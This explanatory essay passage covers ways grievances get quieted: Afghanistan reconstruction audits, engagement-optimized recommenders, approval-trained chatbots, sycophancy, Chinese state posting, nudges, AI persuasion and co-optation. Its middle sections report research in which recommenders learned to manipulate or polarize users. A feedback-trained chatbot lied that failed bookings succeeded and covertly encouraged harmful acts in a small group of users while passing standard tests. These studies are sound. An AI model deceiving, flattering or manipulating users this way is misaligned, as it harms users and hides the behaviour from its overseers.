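The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American oversight office, published its final report in December 2025. According to *Special Inspector General Publishes Afghanistan Audit* (Arroyo, 2025), the report covers $148.2 billion appropriated for reconstruction and describes the mission as a failure. The Media Line's *SIGAR Watchdog Final Report* adds that the office documented 1,327 instances of waste, fraud and abuse, worth between $26 billion and $29.2 billion, or 18% to 20% of the appropriation. The office classed most of this as waste. WBUR's *Wasted money, effort and opportunity in Afghanistan* (2025) quotes the inspectors' conclusion that the mission had promised stability and democracy but "ultimately delivered neither".

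This verdict is consistent with the village trial, since small grants can reduce attacks in eight districts while a national government remains corrupt and dependent on foreign troops. The amount wasted also doesn't show how the rest of the money affected people's grievances.

The office had already criticized how agencies measured success. Its 2018 report *Stabilization* found that agencies under pressure to calm dangerous districts had spent too much money too quickly. *What We Need to Learn* (2021) warned that a project could count as successful if it completed its required tasks, whether or not it contributed to any larger goal. By that standard, the agency in the invented village succeeds once it finishes the well, even if it never asks about the grazing land.

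## What do systems optimized for engagement or approval do to their users?

A video app can measure within seconds whether a user watched what it recommended and adjust its next recommendation, while an aid agency in Afghanistan might wait months for a survey to show whether a well had changed anyone's opinion. If recommendations also change what people like, the app can get a user to watch more of what it recommends by finding videos that suit the user's tastes or by changing those tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. An *induced preference shift* is a change in what people want caused by the system whose success depends on satisfying them.

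### How a recommender learns

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user. It cannot observe users' tastes, so it infers them from behaviour. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes collaborative filtering, a common method that compares users' histories. If people who watched much the same videos as Anna also watched a certain documentary, the system predicts that she will watch it too. Anna could also rate videos, but *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that many companies have stopped relying on ratings because they predict behaviour less well. A system that doesn't use ratings relies on what Anna clicks on, including things she later wishes she had skipped.

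Simple recommendation systems show a user whatever she is most likely to click on now. Some newer ones use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to favour the actions that bring the most reward over many steps. Companies have good reason to plan ahead this way, because a misleading headline may win a click today but lose a reader next month. But software that accounts for a recommendation's later effects can also exploit the way the recommendation changes the user's tastes.

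Suppose Anna uses the app on two evenings, and it shows her ten videos each time. She likes investigative reports about her town, but they are expensive to make, so the app has few good ones and she clicks on six out of ten. If it showed her celebrity clips instead, she would click on only four the first evening, but watching them would give her a taste for more. The app has an endless supply, so she would click on nine the second evening.

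| What the app shows | Clicks, first evening | Clicks, second evening | Total | Total if her taste had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on both evenings | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Clips on both evenings | 4 | 9 | 13 | 8 |

A system that considers one evening at a time shows Anna reports, because they get six clicks and clips get four. If it plans for both evenings, it shows clips, because three extra clicks on the second evening outweigh two fewer on the first. It only needs enough data to find that users who see clips one evening click more the next; it doesn't need any concept of Anna's taste. Designers often give later clicks less weight, but the system still shows clips if a click on the second evening counts for more than two-thirds of a click on the first. Each further evening adds three clicks to the clips' lead.

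Anna may not mind, because people acquire new tastes all the time. Franklin and colleagues point out that people also have preferences about how their preferences form. They may welcome a taste they acquired by learning but object to one that somebody gave them covertly. Anna's clicks cannot show whether she would say she learned this taste or was covertly given it. If the reports she no longer watches were about contaminated wells, the app has also made her less likely to complain, even though nobody scored it on complaints.

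### Simulated users and safe shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this idea on simulated users. They represented each user's taste as an angle, and users engaged more with items whose angles were closer to their own. All the users started near 130 degrees. At each step, they shifted towards tastes that the recommender seemed likely to satisfy, while trying not to stray too far from their current ones. Users whose tastes lay near 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy.

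The researchers trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement (the "myopic" one) and another to plan ahead with reinforcement learning. The one that planned ahead moved users' tastes away from where they started and toward the same narrow range. The myopic recommender did this too, to a lesser degree, so preventing a system from planning ahead does not fully solve the problem.

To decide which shifts were worrying, Carroll and colleagues compared them with two "safe shifts". One was no change from a user's initial tastes. The other was the change that would have occurred if the app had shown items at random, which they used as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They asked how much engagement the same recommendations would have produced in a user with these safer tastes, as in the last column of Anna's table. For the penalized versions, they trained the recommenders to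 maximize the sum of all three scores.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score under initial tastes | Score under tastes after random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The planner got 31% more engagement than the myopic recommender, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty kept tastes much closer to the safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues say it lowered engagement slightly, but the planner's engagement fell by about 30%, to below that of the unpenalized myopic system. A company that earns money from engagement would need another reason to accept that loss.

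A real company also can't look up its users' tastes. The researchers therefore trained a model on 7,500 histories of what simulated users had seen and chosen. It learned to infer the tastes behind those choices and to predict how those tastes would change under a recommender not yet deployed. Its estimates of users' tastes were almost as good as those of a method that knew the true rules. When the researchers trained recommenders on this model's predictions and tested them on the original simulated users, the penalty still worked, with a sum of 15.52 against 3.36 without it. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly but overestimated the unpenalized one's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

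Safe shifts are a cautious standard that can penalize good changes. A system that penalized every departure from people's initial feelings would penalize whoever published the well test results, because the ridge households were relieved to learn that their wells had tested clean.

### Polarizing users to please them later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study a recommender that can influence political opinions. They call it *user tampering* when a system changes users' preferences or beliefs to increase its long-term reward. To test for this, they compare the system's recommendations with those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two differ in any situation, the system is exploiting user tampering.

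In one simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user begins by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Based loosely on research into social media, users are assumed to become more partisan when they see articles from the opposing side. As they do, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rises, up to a maximum of 75%.

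The recommender learned to identify which side a user was on in roughly the first quarter of the session. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side in the second quarter, and showed articles from the user's own side in the second half. Showing a strong-left user seven right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about two clicks. If that raises the chance of a click on left-wing articles to 75%, the last 15 articles get about five more clicks. The recommender used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training, but not on the centrist user, whom it could not polarize.

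A crude alternative that recommended ten articles at random and then stuck with the most successful source earned similar rewards. The recommender could have done about as well with far less tampering, but it kept learning its high-tampering strategy in repeated training runs.

Both studies are simulations in which the researchers wrote the rules for how users' tastes change, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a system that planned ahead would be rewarded for manipulation. The results show that ordinary learning methods can learn to manipulate users when manipulation is rewarded, but not that real people's tastes change in the same way or that any platform has manipulated its users like this.

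### Chatbots trained on approval

AI companies can also train chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings.

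In one setting, a customer asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking software returned an error that the customer couldn't see. Simulated customers tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. This is pacification, since the customer is satisfied but has no booking. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk customers out of wanting to book, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

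In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use or violence, and only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. An auditor could also miss the behavior, because if 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none.

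Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could give its developers false confidence.

This is an early result. Williams and colleagues simulated the users, chose situations in which bad behaviour might earn good ratings, and used models that were small by today's standards. Some of the same problems appeared in other models of up to 27 billion parameters, but the researchers did not test the much more capable systems that companies now deploy.

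### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with real users. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished because the model had become too sycophantic. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of an AI system to flatter users or agree with them more than it should.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers and released it.

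OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. The company had made several changes at once, and neither this statement nor its later one establishes how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, so its effect on users was not always calming. Angry users may give a thumbs-up to responses that tell them their anger is justified.

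### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On average, the models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The Decoder describes one case in which a visitor to a park with no bins had hung rubbish on a tree. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the visitor's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

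Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. People who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who got the disapproving one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. A user who has wronged a friend may therefore leave satisfied but less willing to apologize, and the ratings won't reflect the effect on the friend because only the user rates the conversation.

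Cheng and colleagues used a comparison chatbot that disapproved of users, so criticism may have caused part of the difference they found. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot for comparison in a study of 1,099 people. They found that one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. They did not measure willingness to apologize in that study, so the two results are compatible. But the effect Cheng and colleagues found might be smaller when compared with a neutral chatbot.

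Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks, randomly assigning them to discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use none. People with the flattering chatbot felt more understood by it than people with the neutral one did. But they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with others. The effect is small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

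Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation with a flattering chatbot, people were more likely to feel they had talked about their problem enough than people who had used a neutral one. A tenant who feels that way after telling a chatbot about a broken boiler might not bother to tell the landlord. The researchers asked about conversations with friends, partners and relatives, so extending the finding to landlords is a guess. A chatbot that agrees with the tenant could also make him angrier and more determined to complain.

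### Why feeds often make people angrier

Social media feeds usually reward engagement, and people engage with things that infuriate them. They reply to argue, or share a post so that others can see how bad it is. In *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021), the Washington Post reporters Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported that in 2017 Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. The company later cut the angry face's weight to zero.

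*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compared posts picked by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with the newest posts from accounts users followed. About 800 users judged both sets in February 2023. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest posts, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people fewer posts from the other side.

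It is harder to show that feeds change people's opinions. Before the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to show some users posts in chronological order instead of ranked by Meta's algorithm. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) reports that over three months these users spent less time on the platforms and saw different material, but their political attitudes barely changed. However, Meta took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so its ranking during the study differed somewhat from normal. Three months may also be too short to undo the effects of years of using ranked feeds.

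A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, supports that last possibility. Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports that turning the algorithm on increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move them back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off. Of these field experiments, this one comes closest to showing an induced preference shift, though it doesn't show that the algorithm promoted those accounts because users whose preferences had changed would be easier to engage.

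A feed can also calm people. During the 2024 American election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), they found that moving hostile political posts down the feed warmed users' feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, while moving them up cooled those feelings by a similar amount.

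Whether a feed stirs people up or quiets them depends partly on what it is optimized for. Ranking posts by engagement can make a grievance more visible and the people who hold it angrier. If a town's water authority ran a local news feed and ranked posts by how few complaints followed, the software would tend to bury posts that prompted complaints, whether they were false rumours about the wells or accurate test results.

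## Can a state persuade, distract or nudge people out of a grievance?

A news feed that buries posts about contaminated wells makes it harder for residents to learn what their neighbours have found. A government can also flood the feed with its own posts, so that people who go online to talk about the wells find other things to read. Leaked emails from one Chinese district show how officials do this.

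### Changing the subject on Chinese social media

Chinese internet users have long suspected the government of hiring people to pose as ordinary citizens online. They call them the "50c party", after a rumour that each post earns half a yuan. Most journalists and scholars assumed that the posts argued with the government's critics. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) tested this assumption using emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. An anonymous blogger published the emails in December 2014. They included 43,757 posts from 2013 and 2014, which the writers had sent to the office to prove they had done their assignments.

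Government offices had written 99.3% of the posts, and there was no sign that anyone earned 50 cents per post. The researchers read a random sample of 200 and found none that argued with a critic or taunted a foreign country. They estimate that about 80% of all posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and that another 14% were uncontroversial praise or suggestions. By contrast, arguments or taunts made up 65% of a sample of 128 posts whose writers other internet users had accused of belonging to the 50c party.

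The writers might have reported only their blandest work to the office, so the researchers collected everything posted by the accounts in the emails that were on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Only about 6% of those posts were argumentative. The researchers also looked for similar accounts in 100 other counties and found that 64% of these accounts' posts were cheerleading and about 8% were arguments or taunts. When they messaged a sample of the suspected accounts, 59% of those who replied admitted to this kind of work, compared with 57% of known 50c writers and 19% of ordinary users.

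King and colleagues infer from the timing of the posts that officials wrote them to draw attention away from events that could bring people onto the streets. After riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, in the summer of 2013, the Zhanggong office circulated an email at 5:30 p.m. about popular posts on the violence. By 8 p.m. it was reporting to the city that it had created hundreds of posts on other subjects, including local economic development.

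Shanshan fits that explanation well. The largest burst, more than 18,000 posts honouring martyrs around Qingming, is more ambiguous. Qingming has a history of protest, but it is also the festival when families tend graves, and officials may write about the dead then for that reason alone. King and colleagues accept that ordinary propaganda habits could explain some of the activity.

Their best-known figure is an estimate of 448 million such posts a year across China. They started with 30,215 posts from one year of the emails and multiplied by about five, because they had found about five times as many relevant accounts in the district as the emails mentioned. That gives 0.53 posts per internet user in Zhanggong, a rate they scaled up to Jiangxi and then to the whole country. The calculation uses two different figures for Jiangxi's internet users, about 20 million in one step and 14.7 million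 in the next. Applying the Zhanggong rate directly to China's 618 million users gives about 328 million posts. Both totals are very large, but they depend on other places resembling one district more than a decade ago.

By their estimate, slightly more than half of the posts went to government websites. The other 212 million went to commercial platforms, where they made up about one in 380 of the roughly 80 billion posts a year. (The paper gives one in 178, which is the ratio for all 448 million.) So few posts could hardly drown out a conversation if officials spread them evenly over the year, but they might if officials published many of them on one evening.

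King and colleagues could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone. They cite psychological research in which distraction reduced anger more than dwelling on its cause did. That makes distraction a plausible strategy for a riot in a distant region, which most readers know about only from the news. It should work less well on people with bad tap water, who are reminded of the problem whenever they use it.

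King and colleagues argue that the Chinese government tolerates a great deal of online criticism, which helps it judge local leaders, and intervenes when a discussion could lead to a gathering. On this view, officials may not have been trying to end such grievances, and distraction reduces protests more than it reduces individual complaints.

Measured support also depends heavily on whom one asks. After a draft of the study attracted attention in 2016, the Party-owned newspaper *Global Times* defended "public opinion guidance" and claimed that Chinese society generally agreed it was necessary. Among comments that expressed an opinion, 82% of those on the newspaper's website supported the practice, compared with only 30% on Weibo.

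### Nudges that take the place of policy

A *nudge* changes how people encounter a choice without banning or taxing any of the options. For example, an electricity company might enrol customers in a green tariff unless they opt out, or show them on their bills how much electricity their neighbours use. David Cameron, who set up the first government "nudge unit" as British prime minister, had argued that showing people their neighbours' energy spending could achieve more than "bullying" and "badgering" them.

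Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, two behavioural scientists who spent years developing policies to change individual behaviour, now think they made a mistake. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) distinguishes between seeing a problem as one of individual behaviour (the i-frame) and seeing it as one of rules and institutions (the s-frame). It compares companies that oppose regulation to a slum landlord who blames his tenants' illnesses on poor hand-washing. A well-meaning scientist might respond with a campaign for soap and boiled water, which would probably do little good and could weaken the pressure for laws that require heating, sanitation and safe drinking water.

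If the campaign convinces the tenants, they may stop blaming the landlord. In the terms of Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, they have named an injury but blamed themselves for it, so they never make a claim and the landlord doesn't need to silence or console them.

The most direct evidence that nudges displace other policies comes from experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019). As Chater and Loewenstein summarize them, people who heard about a possible green-energy nudge, including policy makers in one study, became less willing to support a carbon tax. The nudge seemed to give people false hope that they could deal with climate change without a costlier policy. When the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax increased.

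The results of other studies are less consistent. Werfel (2017) randomly asked some Japanese households to report what they did to save energy, and those households then supported a carbon tax less. A study of recycling by Truelove and colleagues (2014) had mixed results. Maki and colleagues (2019) combined many studies and found that environmentally friendly behaviour only slightly reduced support for environmental policy. Loewenstein also helped run the main experiments, so independent replications matter. Most people in these studies had no personal grievance, and a tenant with sewage in the hallway may be harder to distract than a survey respondent thinking about carbon.

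Nudges are also less effective than they first appeared. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) examined 126 randomized trials, covering 23 million people, by two large American nudge units. The average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. The two researchers attribute about 70% of the gap to journals' preference for publishing striking results.

A nudge can change most people's behavior without fixing the underlying problem. When Swiss energy suppliers moved customers to a more expensive green tariff by default, over 85% of individuals stayed on it for years. Chater and Loewenstein point out that this mostly reallocates existing green electricity among customers, with no direct effect on how the country generates power. A government that measured progress by counting households on green tariffs would therefore overstate it.

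The way researchers test policies makes nudges even more attractive. A tax office can send two versions of a letter to thousands of people and compare the results within months, but it can't give half of them a different tax system. Chater and Loewenstein quote a researcher, Hansen, who found it easy to arrange letter experiments with policy makers but got only "strenuous smiles" when he suggested rethinking the policy.

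Governments can still use nudges alongside reforms. Chater and Loewenstein note that campaigns against smoking have combined gruesome warning labels with taxes and bans, and that changes to the system can also fail or backfire. In the town with the contaminated wells, text messages reminding households to use a clean standpipe would be useful while the authority lays pipes. They would become pacification if the authority used them to quiet demands for pipes it did not intend to lay.

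### What AI can talk people into

AI models can hold a separate conversation with each resident, so a government could try to argue people out of a grievance one at a time. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, found that models changed opinions most when researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. That instruction greatly increased the number of checkable claims they made. Such claims can still be false, and changing someone's mind with false claims doesn't redress the grievance.

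Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, went on to test whether models could get people to act. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI model for about seven minutes on average. The model tried to persuade some of them to sign a real petition, for example against facial recognition or for more support for poor children, and discussed a neutral subject such as recycling with others. To count as having signed, a person had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization.

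The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues compared these effects with those in earlier petition experiments and found they were at least as large as the effects of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and often larger. The comparison between AI and human persuaders is only rough because the earlier experiments used widely varying methods.

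The models that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, there was almost no correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing (0.05). In the second experiment, the correlation across eight persuasion strategies was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. With so few points to compare, a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. But other results also suggest that the two effects work differently. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of the eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. An instruction that let the model combine all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

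The models mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but the signatures they gained came mostly from people who already did. This resembles the difference in the earlier complaints formula between *a*, the share of people who feel aggrieved, and *v*, the share of aggrieved people who speak up. An organization could use a persuasive chatbot to raise *v* and collect many more signatures without any change in how many people are harmed or how strongly they feel. Officials who use petitions to measure discontent would overestimate how much it had grown.

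A government that wants fewer petitions would need to talk people out of signing, but these experiments only tested persuading people to sign. Dissuading a supporter might be easier, since the supporter only has to do nothing, or harder, since someone with a real grievance has reasons to distrust a government chatbot. The chatbot that learned to talk customers out of wanting a booking came closer to testing this, but those customers were simulated.

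Hackenburg and colleagues caution that they paid participants, and that it may be hard to hold people's attention for as long outside a survey. Signing a petition is also a small commitment. Attention may be less of a problem for a complaints office, because a resident who opens the water authority's chatbot to report brown water has already started the conversation. The resident may leave it feeling, as some users of flattering assistants do, that they have talked about the problem enough.

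### When elites can choose public opinion

If persuasion becomes cheap, a government can change public opinion instead of following it. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, models which opinions it would then want people to hold. In the model, a ruling elite prefers one of two policies, and its preference may change from one period to the next. It needs the support of half the public to carry out the policy it prefers. It can pay to change how many people support each policy, but large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones.

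Suppose a town votes every year on whether to pay for water pipes. Getting its way is worth 1 to the town government, and changing opinion costs 25 times the square of the change. The government is willing to move opinion by up to 20 percentage points, because 25 × 0.2² = 1. This year the government and 65% of the public oppose the pipes, so the government will win without persuading anyone. But there is an even chance that it will want the pipes next year.

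The cheapest plan is to raise support for pipes from 35% to 40% now. This costs about 0.06 and reduces the expected cost of winning next year from 0.28 to 0.13. The government still gets its way this year, and if the government changes its mind, the public will be easier to sway.

Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull". Polarization here means how evenly the public is split, not how much the two sides dislike each other. An elite with no rival never moves opinion away from an even split, and it moves the public towards one faster when persuasion is cheaper. In the example, if only 20% of the town supported the pipes, the government would leave opinion alone. If AI cut the cost of persuasion from 25 to 4 times the square of the change in support, the government would raise support to 30%.

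A government that already has majority support may still spend on persuasion if a rival could undo that majority. Suppose a different elite will govern next year and always wants the opposite of what the current one wants. The current government wants the pipes, 60% of the public agrees, and there is an 80% chance that it will still want them next year. If it leaves support at 60%, the rival can cheaply bring it down to 50% and cancel the project. If it spends 0.25 to raise support to 70%, the rival would have to spend as much as it could gain, so it doesn't try. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-locks".

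Lower persuasion costs can make this public more united or more divided. When the cost of persuasion falls from 25 to 4, the government has to raise support to 100% to deter its rival, and in this example doing so is still worth the cost. If the cost falls further, no level of support deters the rival. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, two rival elites move the public back to an even split when costs are low.

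An authority scored on complaints would want everyone to be content, but a ruling elite in the model doesn't value contentment for its own sake. In the first example, it makes more people want pipes that it doesn't currently plan to lay.

Kunievsky's model assumes that elites can persuade the public and works out how they would use that power, so it isn't evidence that they have it. It also assumes that opinion is equally hard to move in either direction. In a real town, a government should find it harder to convince people that bad water is good than that it is bad, because they can smell it or have it tested. The public in the model never notices or resists what the elite is doing. Kunievsky leaves the elite's motives open, so the elite could even be a well-meaning government building support for a policy that people need.

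### Honest persuasion and manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort definitions of manipulation by four features: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts with intent, whether people are unaware of the attempt, and whether it harms them. They describe covertness, the third feature, as one way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. People who don't know someone is trying to influence them can't consent to it and may not resist influence they wouldn't have wanted.

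By this test, the posts from Zhanggong were manipulative even when they contained nothing false, because readers took the officials who wrote them for ordinary citizens. The same slogans on a poster from the propaganda office would not be covert. The petition experiments also involved concealment, since the researchers told the models to hide that they were trying to persuade people and informed participants only afterwards. Nudges vary in how open they are. Chater and Loewenstein say that a default can become a "mandate by subterfuge" if people aren't sufficiently aware of it. A default that makes people organ donors unless they opt out may save lives, but some object that it bypasses people's reasoning.

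Covertness is hard to measure. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may itself prompt them to say yes. The designers of a complex system may also not understand its methods well enough to disclose them.

Openness also doesn't make persuasion honest. The water authority could sign a leaflet about a small, real fall in solvent levels and still mislead residents by leaving out the safe limit. To persuade honestly, a state must give true reasons that bear on the complaint, include any fact that would reverse their meaning, and let people check the reasons and disagree without being punished.

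Even honest persuasion can pacify people without redressing their grievance. Suppose the authority opens its accounts and shows that it cannot afford the pipes for five years. Residents check the figures, accept them and stop complaining. The authority has not manipulated them, but their water still contains solvent and they were right to complain about it.

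## When does including critics change policy, and when does it only quiet them?

Residents who have checked the water authority's accounts may want a say in how it spends the money. The authority could give their representatives votes on the budget, or it could offer them seats on the Water Users' Panel, which pays a small stipend but has no votes. Either could reduce complaints, but only votes would give residents power over the budget.

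### Sharing power or only responsibility

The sociologist Philip Selznick defined co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) as bringing new people into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to the organization. He developed the idea in a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the American government created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region.

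The authority did this in two ways. In return for their support, it let the region's agricultural colleges and their allies in the Farm Bureau, a powerful farmers' organization, run much of its farm programme. These groups gained real influence. The authority gave up its policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs in public hands, and it sided with these groups against federal agencies that worked with poorer farmers. Selznick called this *informal* co-optation because the authority did not openly acknowledge the bargain. The authority also organized ordinary farmers into local associations that helped carry out its programmes. In this *formal* co-optation, the farmers shared responsibility for decisions but had little power over them.

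In Selznick's account, including outsiders changed policy in favour of those who were already powerful. *Power Plays*, a later history that re-examines his study, stresses conflicts within the New Deal and "ruthless domination", so bargains with local interests may explain less of the authority's behaviour than he thought.

### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, an American federal programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods. Her *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens had over the result.

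| Rung | What citizens can do | One of Arnstein's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | Poor black farmers in Alabama elect the board of their own marketing cooperative |
| 7. Delegated power | Outvote officials on a plan | Residents in New Haven hold 11 of 21 seats on a planning board |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate with officials and block plans | Residents in Philadelphia hold 5 of 11 seats and review plans before the city council sees them |
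| 5. Placation | Advise while officials decide | A city puts a few hand-picked poor people on a public board |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions | Officials hold a hearing or conduct a survey |
| 3. Informing | Listen | An official in Providence explains in technical terms why the white half of a neighbourhood should get four of six playgrounds |
| 2. Therapy | Accept help with their supposed failings | A father complains that a hospital sent his dying baby home, and a local board invites him to child-care sessions |
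| 1. Manipulation | Endorse the plan | Members of a neighbourhood council sign a proposal that nobody has properly explained |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs nonparticipation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. The Water Users' Panel belongs on the fifth rung.

Consultation can still change policy. Planners in Denver thought poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The planners dropped the classes and agreed to create credit institutions. Because the planners had misunderstood the problem, listening was enough to correct the plan. In Providence, the residents endorsed the official's proposal even though they had already pointed out the unequal split of playgrounds.

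Critics may need to be able to cause trouble when officials don't want to give something up. Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so only after angry demands. Philadelphia's residents won seats after threatening to mobilize the neighbourhood against the city's grant application. This suggests that critics who stop organizing when they join a panel lose much of their influence over it.

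Arnstein supported a redistribution of power and meant her ladder to be provocative. Her cases illustrate the argument but don't test it. She acknowledged that real programmes are less tidy than the ladder. A city might hire critics because it needs their skills or because it wants to silence them, and she said that some mayors privately boasted of hiring critics to silence them. Residents can also win full control of a programme and still get no redress because it has no money. A residents' board without a budget for pipes would have to leave the wells as they are.

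### Seats and spoils under authoritarian rule

Dictators also include critics, often by giving them seats in a legislature. Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski, in *Cooperation, Cooptation, and Rebellion under Dictatorships* (2006), model a ruler who needs outsiders to cooperate and not rebel. The ruler can offer them policy concessions or *rents*, meaning money and privileges that come with a position. A legislature gives the two sides a place to bargain without street protests. In the model, rulers concede more when they need more cooperation or face a greater threat.

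Policy concessions reach everyone affected, so they can cost an authority more than rents, such as comfortable posts, given only to a protest's leaders. Suppose five organizers lead 2,000 households in a protest over water. Filters for every household would cost 1 million, while five posts at 20,000 each would cost 100,000. The posts end the protest if the followers go home when their leaders do. If new organizers keep replacing the old ones, the posts will cost as much as the filters once the authority has bought off 50 people.

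Reuter and Robertson (2015), in *Legislatures, Cooptation and Protest in Contemporary Authoritarian Regimes*, tested whether giving opposition leaders legislative posts reduced protest in Russia. They combined data on who held leadership positions in 83 regional legislatures with two datasets on opposition protest. They conclude that these posts helped reduce protest, and argue that opposition leaders demobilized their supporters in return for opportunities to enrich themselves. This differs from the view that legislatures calm people by representing them.

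However, the regions did not hand out posts at random. They may have favoured opposition parties that were already becoming less troublesome, in which case the calm would be wrongly attributed to the posts. Gorokhov (2025) notes in *Co-Optation of the Opposition in Regional Elections in Russia* that studies of what leads to co-optation have contradictory results, which makes this possibility harder to rule out.

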